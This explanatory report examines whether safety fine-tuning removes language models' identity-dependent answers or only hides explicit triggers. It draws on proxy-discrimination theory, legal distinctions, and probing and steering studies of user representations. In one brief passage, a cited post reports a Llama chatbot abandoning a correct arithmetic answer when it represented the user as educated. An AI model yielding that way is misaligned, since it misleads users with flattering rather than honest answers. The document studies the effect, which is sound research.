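# Does safety fine-tuning remove user-conditioned behavior or only hide its explicit triggers?

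## The question and the answers it could have

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. These models can answer the same request differently depending on who appears to have sent it. Developers train them not to treat people differently by race, gender or religion. That training may remove the dependence on identity, or it may only stop the model from changing its answers when someone states an identity outright.

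Suppose four people have each been losing weight for two days without knowing why, and each asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. One adds, "I am a Black man." Another doesn't mention race but signs as Tyrone, a name that many Americans associate with Black men. A third writes "I done had unexplained weight loss", a construction from African American English, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The fourth adds nothing to the question. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) built 14.8 million prompts much like these for *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, with questions about health, salaries and the law. A chatbot can give different answers to the same message, so such studies compare averages over many requests rather than single pairs of answers.

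User-conditioned behavior is a difference in a model's response to the same request, caused by who the user is or seems to be. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The man who states his race gives an explicit cue. The name and the dialect are implicit cues because they signal the attribute without stating it. Each can serve as a proxy, a feature that stands in for the attribute because the two tend to occur together. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender and wording, classifies a sign-off name as explicit, but this report classifies names as implicit.

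Implicit cues are also much weaker signals than explicit statements. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated that the user was Black, 9.7% of those in dialect, and 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a name. Prompts with no cue are not a neutral baseline either, since two smaller models in the study, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2, guessed "White" for nearly all of them.

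Some adaptation to the user is welcome. Age and sex affect the right answer to many medical questions, and a ten-year-old needs a simpler explanation than an engineer does. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the reading level of answers varied more with the user's age and education after instruction tuning, which may well be an improvement. Whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect is harder to judge, and Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, leave that decision to the dialect's speakers. A test for unfair treatment therefore needs questions whose right answer does not depend on identity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) had a medical doctor check that every symptom met this condition, and their salary questions already included the job title, location, education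 and experience that should determine the salary.

### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting each next word or part of a word in a vast collection of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world and about how different people write, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question.

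Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of example dialogues. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has.

The next stage is training on feedback. People or another AI model compare candidate answers and mark the better one. In the classic version, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the developer uses these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict human preferences. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable while limiting how much the language model changes. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

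Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training, or post-training, that teaches a model to refuse, neutralize or avoid harmful and discriminatory responses. It can enter through both the example dialogues and the feedback. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers published the training data, the safety portion of the example dialogues holds 110,295 items. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had a language model classify these items and found that 5.1%, or roughly 5,600, mention race. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that what a model learns from explicit mentions of race will generalize to a man who signs as Tyrone without stating his race. The tuned model is the model after post-training.

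There is a general reason to suspect that the later stages hide more than they remove. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Jain and colleagues, as reported in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), made a related argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a wrapper around capabilities that remain in place. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives evidence that a model can hold information its answers do not use. Laubrock asked models whether a German text had a human or an AI author. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training mainly changed how the answer drew on that internal information. Authorship is very different from a user's race,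 but the distinction between what a model holds and what its answer uses matters just as much here.

### Four possible results

Safety fine-tuning may remove the conditioning. If it does, the four people with the unexplained weight loss get the same advice on average, however they reveal who they are. A few gaps in hiring fit this outcome. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports one that shrinks from 7.1% to 0.2% between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3.

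Safety fine-tuning may instead suppress the conditioning only when the user states the attribute. A man who writes that he is Black would get the standard answer, while a user named Tyrone or one who writes in dialect would still get a different one. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found something similar in tests of stereotypes, where explicit bias fell as alignment training went on and implicit bias stayed about level.

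Another possibility is that the model still infers identity from cues after fine-tuning, but the inference affects only some tasks. For example, the model might still associate the name Tyrone with Black men and suggest a lower salary because of it, while its weight-loss advice stays the same. Such a model would pass an audit that asked only medical questions.

Lastly, training may add user-conditioned behavior that the base model lacked, or reverse the behavior it had. Wang and colleagues report such an effect in hiring, where tuned models favored Black and female candidates far more than their base models did.

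These results can occur together. *Monocultural Biases* also associates post-training with a stronger bias against older applicants, so the same training can shrink one gap and widen another. Any answer therefore has to specify the attribute, cue and task it covers.

| Result of safety fine-tuning | Explicit cues | Implicit cues | Internal readouts | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No gap | No gap | The attribute may still be readable, but changing it inside the model leaves the answer as it was | No return of the gap beyond what a control model shows |
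| Suppression when stated | Little or no gap, or a stock refusal | Gap about as large as in the base model | The attribute is readable after both kinds of cue; safety responses follow only the stated one | The gap for stated attributes can come back quickly |
| Survival in some tasks | Gap in some tasks | Gap in some tasks | The attribute is readable in all tasks; changing it moves the answer in some | The gap can spread to tasks where it was absent |
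| New or reversed conditioning | Gap larger than in the base model, or opposite in sign | The same, if the training carries over to implicit cues | The answer depends on the attribute more than in the base model, or in the other direction | The new gap may shrink back toward the base model's |

Researchers take internal readouts with probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A successful probe doesn't rule out any row of the table, including removal, because a model can represent the user without using that representation in its response. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) makes the same point about base models, which could encode a bias internally without acting on it. Steering is the stronger test because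 it changes the activations along a chosen direction and checks whether the response changes.

The effects of further training are just as easy to misread. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing a behavior at first and keeping it suppressed. It tests durability by retraining on data that originally induced the behavior and by training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The test with unrelated data is more informative, because a model shown examples of a behavior may simply learn it again, but it still needs a control. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), models trained to ignore cues in their prompts followed them more again after 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, but so did the original model, which had never had the corrective training. When the researchers subtracted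 the original model's increase, the apparent relapse in the Gemma models was within noise.

### The user and the third party

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* distinguishes first-person fairness, which concerns how a chatbot treats its user, from third-person fairness, which concerns how it judges someone else. A chatbot that gives a user named Tyrone different medical advice raises the first concern, while one that ranks Tyrone's résumé lower for a recruiter raises the second, because the recruiter is the user. The paper notes that research has mostly studied third-person fairness, in settings such as résumé screening and credit scoring.

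Many studies of how models judge third parties are used as evidence about how models treat users. Tonneau and colleagues, whose own prompts all come from users, cite a study of hiring decisions among the work showing that models condition their behavior on names. The study supports that general claim, but it does not show that a model gives different advice to a user named Tyrone. Word-association tests are even less direct evidence about users. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models choose which Indian caste fits a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred", a task that gives the user no identity.

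The two kinds of behavior could easily differ. A résumé screen looks like a decision that anti-discrimination rules cover, and a model may have learned to be careful there. In a request for advice, the cue appears in the conversation, and nobody has asked the model to judge a person. Some published results even point in opposite directions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, tuned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than identical White ones, whereas in the study by Kearney and colleagues, tuned models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. The studies used different models and cues, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but the difference is reason enough not to treat one kind of result as evidence of the other.

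### Why the comparison needs a before and an after

Suppose a tuned model tells users with distinctively Black names to see a doctor 5 percentage points less often than users who give no name. That is a disparity, and it matters to the people affected whatever its origin. What safety fine-tuning did to it depends on a number the study does not contain. Write $G(c)$ for the gap that a cue $c$ produces, meaning the average response with the cue minus the average response without it. The effect of training is then

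$$\Delta(c) = G_{\text{tuned}}(c) - G_{\text{base}}(c).$$

The gap in the tuned model is not enough to show how training changed it. For example, if the tuned gap is −5 and the base gap was 0, training created the disparity. If the base gap was also −5, training left the disparity unchanged. If it was −20, training removed three quarters of the disparity, and if it was +5, training reversed it.

Much of the best-known work is of this kind. Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before their questions and found that the tuned Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. This shows that a finished product has user-conditioned behavior, but not where the behavior came from. Haq and Saldías (2026) go further in *Dialect vs Demographics* and suggest that safety training acts as a "lexical gate" that reacts to identity words. The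 two tuned models they tested refused more often when a user said he was Black, and almost never when the instruction was in dialect. Base models rarely refuse, so post-training probably contributed to those refusals. But the dialect prompts also produced more negative content, and without results from the base models, nobody can tell whether training caused that or only failed to prevent it.

Kumar and colleagues use Grok 4.1, which seldom refuses, as a substitute for a less aligned model and compare it with others such as Claude Haiku 4.5. But these models come from different companies and differ in far more than their safety training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) audited seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found several small preferences for women and for applicants with Black-sounding names. Overcorrection by safety training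 may explain these preferences, but the study didn't include earlier versions of the same models, so it couldn't test this.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model has two limits. First, the base model answers questions badly, so a small gap between groups can mean that it was hardly responding to the prompt. In the hiring experiments of Wang and colleagues, the base models barely reacted even to qualifications, so they treated candidates almost equally partly because little in the file affected their answers. Second, the comparison captures the effects of all post-training, of which safety training is only one part. Checkpoints saved after each stage help show which stage caused a change. Kou and colleagues used them to show that replies can look uniform across users while the training step that produced them still favors some varieties of English over others.

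Few developers publish that much. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every stage, checkpoint and dataset, but it reports that Qwen 3 32B, one of the two models Kearney and colleagues tested, has no published base model.

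## Why a proxy keeps working when the protected attribute is removed

Employers and lenders faced a simpler version of this problem before chatbots existed. One way to try to stop a scoring system from discriminating by race is to delete race from its data, which researchers call blindness or unawareness. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that few researchers favor this approach, because a system that learns from data can in effect rebuild the missing attribute from what is left. A language model would have much the same problem if safety fine-tuning covered only stated identities.

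### What survives when the label is deleted

Systems that learn from past decisions also learn the prejudice in those decisions. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave US employment regulators the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A system trained on that record can learn to reject female and Black applicants without any data on sex or race. Researchers call this redundant encoding, because other features already contain the information in the deleted one. In the usual theoretical account, a system with enough features can identify race with near certainty. However, *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of 7.7 million patients' health records, points out that little empirical evidence supports this.

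A small example shows how quickly the information adds up. Suppose that group A makes up 30% of job applicants, and that 60% of A but only 5% of everyone else attended a certain school. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a graduate of the school belongs to A is

$$P(A \mid \text{school}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.180}{0.215} \approx 0.84.$$

Suppose also that 50% of A and 10% of everyone else live in a certain neighborhood. The address alone gives a probability of about 68%. For an applicant with both cues it is

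$$P(A \mid \text{both}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.50}{0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.05 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.0900}{0.0935} \approx 0.96.$$

Multiplying the percentages like this assumes that school and address are independent within each group. If the school's graduates were equally likely to live in the neighborhood regardless of group, the address would add no information and the probability would stay at 84%.

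Now suppose that past reviewers scored members of A 10 points lower than equally qualified applicants. A system trained to predict those scores learns to deduct 10 points from anyone labeled A. If the employer deletes the label and retrains the system, the prediction with the smallest average squared error deducts 10 points multiplied by the probability that the applicant belongs to A.

| School | Neighborhood | Probability of A | Points deducted | Share of A | Share of everyone else |
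|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 96% | 9.6 | 30% | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | 74% | 7.4 | 30% | 4.5% |
| No | Yes | 47% | 4.7 | 20% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 9% | 0.9 | 20% | 85.5% |

Members of A now lose 6.2 points on average, and everyone else loses 1.6. Deleting the label has therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from 10 points to 4.6. But it barely helped the 30% of A who have both cues, and it introduced a penalty for the few people outside A who share their school and address. Adding other informative cues would bring the gap back toward 10 points.

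Proxy discrimination can occur without anyone intending it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a predictive system uses whatever correlates with its target, regardless of why the correlation holds. When a forbidden attribute helps predict the target, any feature that correlates with the attribute supplies some of the same predictive information. If obvious proxies such as zip codes are also banned, the system relies on less obvious ones.

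Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias, and restoring the missing variable tests for it. In the example, a system that is given the school but not the group label deducts 6.8 points more from the school's graduates than from other applicants. If the employer puts the label back and retrains the system, that difference drops to zero, because the label accounts for the whole penalty and the school was only a substitute for it.

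Prince and Schwarcz think the risk of proxy discrimination depends on why the forbidden attribute predicts the outcome. The risk is greatest when the attribute itself causes the outcome, as a genetic variant causes cancer, and lowest when the attribute only stands in for something measurable, such as a college degree. In the latter case, better data can reduce discrimination. Better data on qualifications would not help in the example, though, because the scores the system learns to predict already contain the penalty.

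### Where the definitions disagree

Almost all writers on proxies start from an association with the protected attribute, but they disagree about what else proxy discrimination requires. Let $Z$ be the protected attribute, $P$ the suspected proxy and $R$ the system's result. Tschantz calls the association between $P$ and $Z$ the proxy's capacity, and uses the term proxy use for cases where $P$ helps cause $R$. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) also treats capacity and use as the two primary elements. Capacity alone is a very weak condition, since nearly any two interesting variables are somewhat correlated.

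Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require both elements and look for them inside the program. They split a program into an intermediate computation, with result $X$, and the remaining steps that take $X$ as an input. The strength of $X$ as a proxy is

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ perfectly predict each other and 0 if they are independent. The influence of $X$ is the probability that the final result changes when the program replaces one person's $X$ with that of another person drawn at random. If the strength is at least $\varepsilon$ and the influence at least $\delta$, the program has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-proxy use.

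To tell whether a program uses a proxy for race, it helps to examine its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code and refuses two others, again one of each. Zip codes reveal race here, but the bank's rule doesn't sort by race, so Datta and colleagues find no proxy use. Another bank favors mostly white zip codes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers no longer correlate with race, but one step of its program still sorts applicants by race and affects the result, and an audit of the offers alone would miss this.

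On their measure, the school scores only about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though attending it is strong evidence of belonging to A. The score is low because it averages over all applicants, and not attending is much weaker evidence of not belonging to A, since 40% of A went elsewhere.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define the problem by cause and effect. They draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has potential proxy discrimination if a path leads from the protected attribute through a proxy to the result. It has no actual proxy discrimination if, for every pair of values $p$ and $p'$,

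$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')).$$

The notation $do(P=p)$ means that an experimenter sets the proxy to $p$ instead of observing it. An experimenter can't change a person's race but can easily change the name on a résumé. This is why Kilbertus and colleagues separate the attribute from its proxies. Correspondence audits use the same logic when they submit matched cases that differ only in an identity cue.

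Their framework gives another reason why deletion fails. Suppose living in the neighborhood reduces people's work experience by two years on average, perhaps because few employers are nearby, and a system awards 3 points for each year. The neighborhood then lowers scores by 6 points through experience, even if the address is not an input. To cancel that effect, the system has to use the address and add 6 points for people who live there. In general, if the proxy changes another feature by $\beta$ and the system gives that feature a weight of $\lambda_X$, the proxy needs a weight of $-\lambda_X\beta$. Deleting the proxy sets its weight to zero and leaves the indirect effect in place.

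Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose system charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

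A definition that required only association and influence would also call the Facebook group a proxy for race. The definitions also disagree about the bank that disguised its lending. Datta and colleagues would count that case, but Prince and Schwarcz would first need to find disproportionate harm. Tschantz finds a problem with the causal approach too. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might prefer applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. This willingness is a proxy for low costs, but neither causes the other, since both come from good health. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as an effect of the attribute, so their definition would miss this proxy.

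Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. For user-conditioned behavior, the distinction between capacity and use is probably the most helpful, since it parallels the distinction between what a model represents about its user and what its answer depends on.

### Why nobody can simply remove all proxies

The school in the example indicated only group membership, but real features usually carry other information too. Suppose the school also teaches a skill worth 4 points on the job. A system without the group label would then deduct 2.8 points for attending, which is the 6.8-point penalty minus the 4-point credit. Removing the school from the data would remove both the penalty and the credit.

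Barocas and Selbst describe how Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Because of residential segregation, that distance could also correlate strongly with race. Evolv stopped using it, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify keeping it anyway.

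Tschantz gives a clearer example. A test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but it is also the right way to predict who will have sickle-cell anemia, so calling it a proxy for race seems wrong however strong the correlation is. Datta and colleagues leave it to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice human experts, to decide whether a particular proxy use is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst mark some variables as "resolving", meaning that the protected attribute may legitimately affect the result through them. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Whether choice of department excuses the difference is a moral question. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that one cannot in general tell from statistics on applicants and decisions whether unexcused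 discrimination remains.

Even a feature's capacity to act as a proxy depends on context. The language a family speaks at home better predicts immigration once the country is known, and a correlation can be strong in Atlanta but absent across Georgia. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to protect algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes for them. Such a rule needs a definition of a proxy, which *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls "far from obvious".

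A better fix for the school is to include the group label during training, so that the system learns a 10-point penalty for A and a separate 4-point credit for the school, and then drop the penalty when scoring applicants. Prince and Schwarcz include such models among their proposed remedies. However, these models require data on the protected attribute, and using that data may create another legal problem.

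### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group. Intentionally using a proxy is disparate treatment. The classic case is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black areas to avoid Black customers. When a system finds a proxy by itself, the case normally falls under disparate impact, and the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

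That defense works rather well for accurate systems. Barocas and Selbst told the regulators that proxies are a problem of models that are "too good", and that a model that accurately predicts a legitimate job-related trait may well pass. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* adds that a developer must take the protected attribute into account to avoid disparate impact, even though the system must ignore it to avoid disparate treatment.

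US federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order could not repeal the employment statute, under which workers can still bring such claims themselves.

EU law separates direct from indirect discrimination, and direct discrimination requires no intent. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The school in the example is much less closely tied to group A than pregnancy is to sex, so a rule based on it would more likely count as indirect discrimination, which an employer may try to justify. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that screen job applicants or score consumers' credit as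 high-risk. Most of these rules concern employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, so they may not cover a chatbot that advises one user less urgently than another to see a doctor.

### A test for proxy capacity

Lenders already screen their data for proxies, often through informal reviews with no agreed threshold. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a standard procedure. It divides a feature's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of members of the protected group, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold $T$.

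The threshold depends on the size of the group. A fixed cutoff of 95% would demand far more evidence for a small group than for a large one. Sharma therefore fixes the Bayes factor $B$, which is how many times more common the region's values are among members than among non-members, and calculates

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population. The paper's illustrative choice is $B = 19$. For group A, with $\pi = 0.30$, this gives a threshold of 89%. The school has a Bayes factor of 12 (60% divided by 5%) and the neighborhood has one of 5, so both pass the test. Together they reach 60, well above the limit. Sharma acknowledges that features can pass one by one and still reveal the group jointly.

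Within that limit, the test catches patterns that averages miss. In one synthetic dataset, members of the group were concentrated in a narrow range of a feature's values. At the strongest setting, they made up 91% of the most revealing region, even though the ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02.

The second part of the framework alters a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A separate model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each person from the other features. Training rewards it for making the feature less revealing and penalizes large corrections. On census data from California, Sharma used the adjuster on education, which the test had flagged for people whose race was recorded as "some other race alone". With one setting, the Bayes factor fell from 3.2 to 1.5, and the feature kept about 77% of its contribution to the accuracy of income predictions.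 The test had flagged education only because Sharma lowered the limit from 19 to 3 for this experiment, so whether a feature is flagged can depend on the limit each company chooses. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

Even a successful adjustment leaves the main question open, because the test measures whether the input could reveal the group, not whether the decision uses that information. The adjuster also relies on the remaining features being able to jointly reveal the group, so a powerful system trained on those features might still find it.

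### When the input is ordinary language

All these methods assume a list of input variables, but a language model's input is text, and any part of the text can work as a proxy: a name, a street, a spelling, a grammatical construction, or a choice of polite phrase. A developer can't delete dialect the way they would delete a column from a table, because the user's question is written in that dialect.

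Weak cues also accumulate easily in text. Suppose a message contains ten small features of wording, each 1.5 times as common in group A as elsewhere. One feature alone would raise the probability of A only from 30% to 39%. If the features are independent within each group, their Bayes factors multiply to about 58, and all ten together raise the probability to 96%, the same as for the school and neighborhood together. Real features of wording overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be lower. But an audit that tested the features one at a time would find each one harmless and miss their combined effect.

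Sharma suggests applying the framework to a chatbot's incoming messages. A classifier would use the whole text to estimate the probability that the user belongs to a group, and a second component would rewrite revealing messages, for example by removing references to identity or changing dialect into standard English. Sharma has not tested this and notes that researchers have not extensively checked whether such rewriting preserves meaning. Rewriting could also remove relevant information, since a message about sickle-cell anemia or pregnancy reveals something about the user that the answer needs.

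Proxies can arise more easily in a language model than in the hiring example. The hiring system shifted the penalty to the applicant's school only when the employer retrained it without the label. A language model can learn proxies without such retraining, because its pretraining data already contained racial labels, names, dialects and places together, and it could learn associations with all of them at once. If safety fine-tuning weakens only the model's reaction to the label, its reactions to names, dialects and places can remain unchanged.

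## What a language model represents about its user

The name Tyrone could change a model's advice directly, as any word in a prompt can, or the model could infer from it that the user is Black and answer accordingly. If "I am a Black man" and "Tyrone" activate the same user representation, safety fine-tuning that teaches a model not to act on that representation when users state their race might also protect users who only sign their names. There is less reason to expect this if the model processes the two cues separately.

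### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, each list contains 2,880 numbers. To train a probe for gender, researchers run conversations with users of known gender through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. They then fit a classifier, the probe, to predict gender from these activations and test it on new conversations. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights.

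Most probes are linear. For activations $h$, a linear probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and calculates

$$P(\text{female} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The probe's weights define a direction, and its predicted probability rises as the activations move along that direction. Researchers prefer simple probes because a more powerful classifier could compute the user's gender from the activations even if the language model had not computed it.

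Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model writes its response:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction for the attribute, often taken from the probe's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. The conversation stays the same, so any systematic difference in the response comes from the altered activations.

Suppose a model had only two activations, $h = (2, 1)$, and the probe had weights $w = (1, -1)$ and bias $b = 0$. The probe's score is then 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the user is female. Subtracting $w$ from $h$ gives $(1, 2)$, which lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. The probe's output had to change because the researcher moved the activations along the probe's own direction, so steering is informative only if the model's response also changes.

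### Reading the user from a conversation

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Meta's chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B. They used conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To read an attribute, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained a probe on the activations that followed. These reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

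To steer the chatbot, the researchers trained separate "control probes" on activations at the end of the user's message. Steering along these directions had the intended effect in 93% to 100% of tests. For example, when a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot mentioned direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

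The blog post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a less obvious effect in the same chatbot. When a user wrongly disputed its answer to an arithmetic problem, the chatbot almost always gave in if it represented the user as educated, but usually kept its answer if it represented the user as uneducated.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open models and found linear directions for the same four attributes. They used causal mediation analysis to measure how cues in the text changed the user representation and how changes in the representation affected the response. The results suggested that the representation helped determine the response in every model they tested. They acknowledge that the measurements are delicate, because a cue to identity usually changes other things about the text too.

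### What the words alone reveal

The high accuracy of the reading probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary text classifier predicted the users' attributes almost as well without access to a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained this classifier on the conversations from the 2024 study, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, with more weight on rarer ones.

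| Attribute | Chance | Text classifier, whole conversation | Text classifier, user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the 95% confidence interval of the text classifier, and every control probe scores below the classifier's estimate.

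A probe may be able to predict a user's age from a model's activations even if the model has never inferred it, because the activations are computed from the text and preserve much of what it contains. If a user mentions grandchildren and a pension, for example, a probe could predict age from activations that only record those words. To show that the model infers something about the user, a probe has to find information that a classifier trained on the same examples could not learn from the words themselves. A probe with 98% accuracy doesn't show this if a classifier using word frequencies is also 98% accurate.

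The role-played conversations make the problem worse, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote them to display the attribute. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. The classifier had therefore learned some of GPT-3.5's role-playing style. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had already criticized the same data because the attributes appear mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote it.

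Garg proposes to report how much of the possible improvement over the text a probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the text classifier's score, and the ceiling is the best possible score, which Garg sets to 1 here. For gender, the probe achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor. For education, $U$ is negative. The floors are so high that a difference of one or two points changes $U$ a lot, so Garg relies mainly on the direct comparison.

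Other well-known probes pass this test. One study trained probes to separate true from false comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes reached 97% accuracy, while the text classifier was at chance (49%). Garg's objection therefore concerns the evidence for user representations, not probing in general. Garg also stresses that Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user, and that these conversations can't settle whether it does.

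### Training on statements and testing on hints

The truth probes did well because their training and test examples had little wording in common. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar design to probe for user demographics. They trained probes on 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The messages mention a neighbor so that the probes learn to distinguish the user from other people. They then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation.

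In Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, the probe ranked a typically female first name above a typically male one about 99% of the time. It did about as well at separating surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, the gender reading for each job correlated at 0.87 with the share of its US workers who are women.

A text classifier trained on the explicit statements would have little basis to connect the name Jamal with race. The connection must come from what the language model learned in pretraining, so this design addresses much of Garg's objection. The result also suggests that explicit and implicit cues activate a shared direction. That direction could represent the user or a looser association, such as "this text has to do with Black people." One could test this by naming the user's friend Jamal instead of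 the user and checking whether the probe's output changes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained their probes on stated identities, then tested what happens when a conversation's topics suggest one. They built 14,000 conversations from templates for tuned versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. After an introduction, the simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically linked to a group, as when a user calls miso soup their favorite food.

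When users had not stated their identity, stereotyped topics changed how the probe classified them in all three models. In Gemma, the probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. The stereotypes also strongly affected surprisal, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to each possible continuation of "I think the race of this user is".

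A stated identity usually reduced these effects but did not always prevent them. When users said they were white and then discussed topics associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. The same happened with gender for users who said they were non-binary. Across these cases, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama retained stated identities better, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender for some users up to 38.6% of the time.

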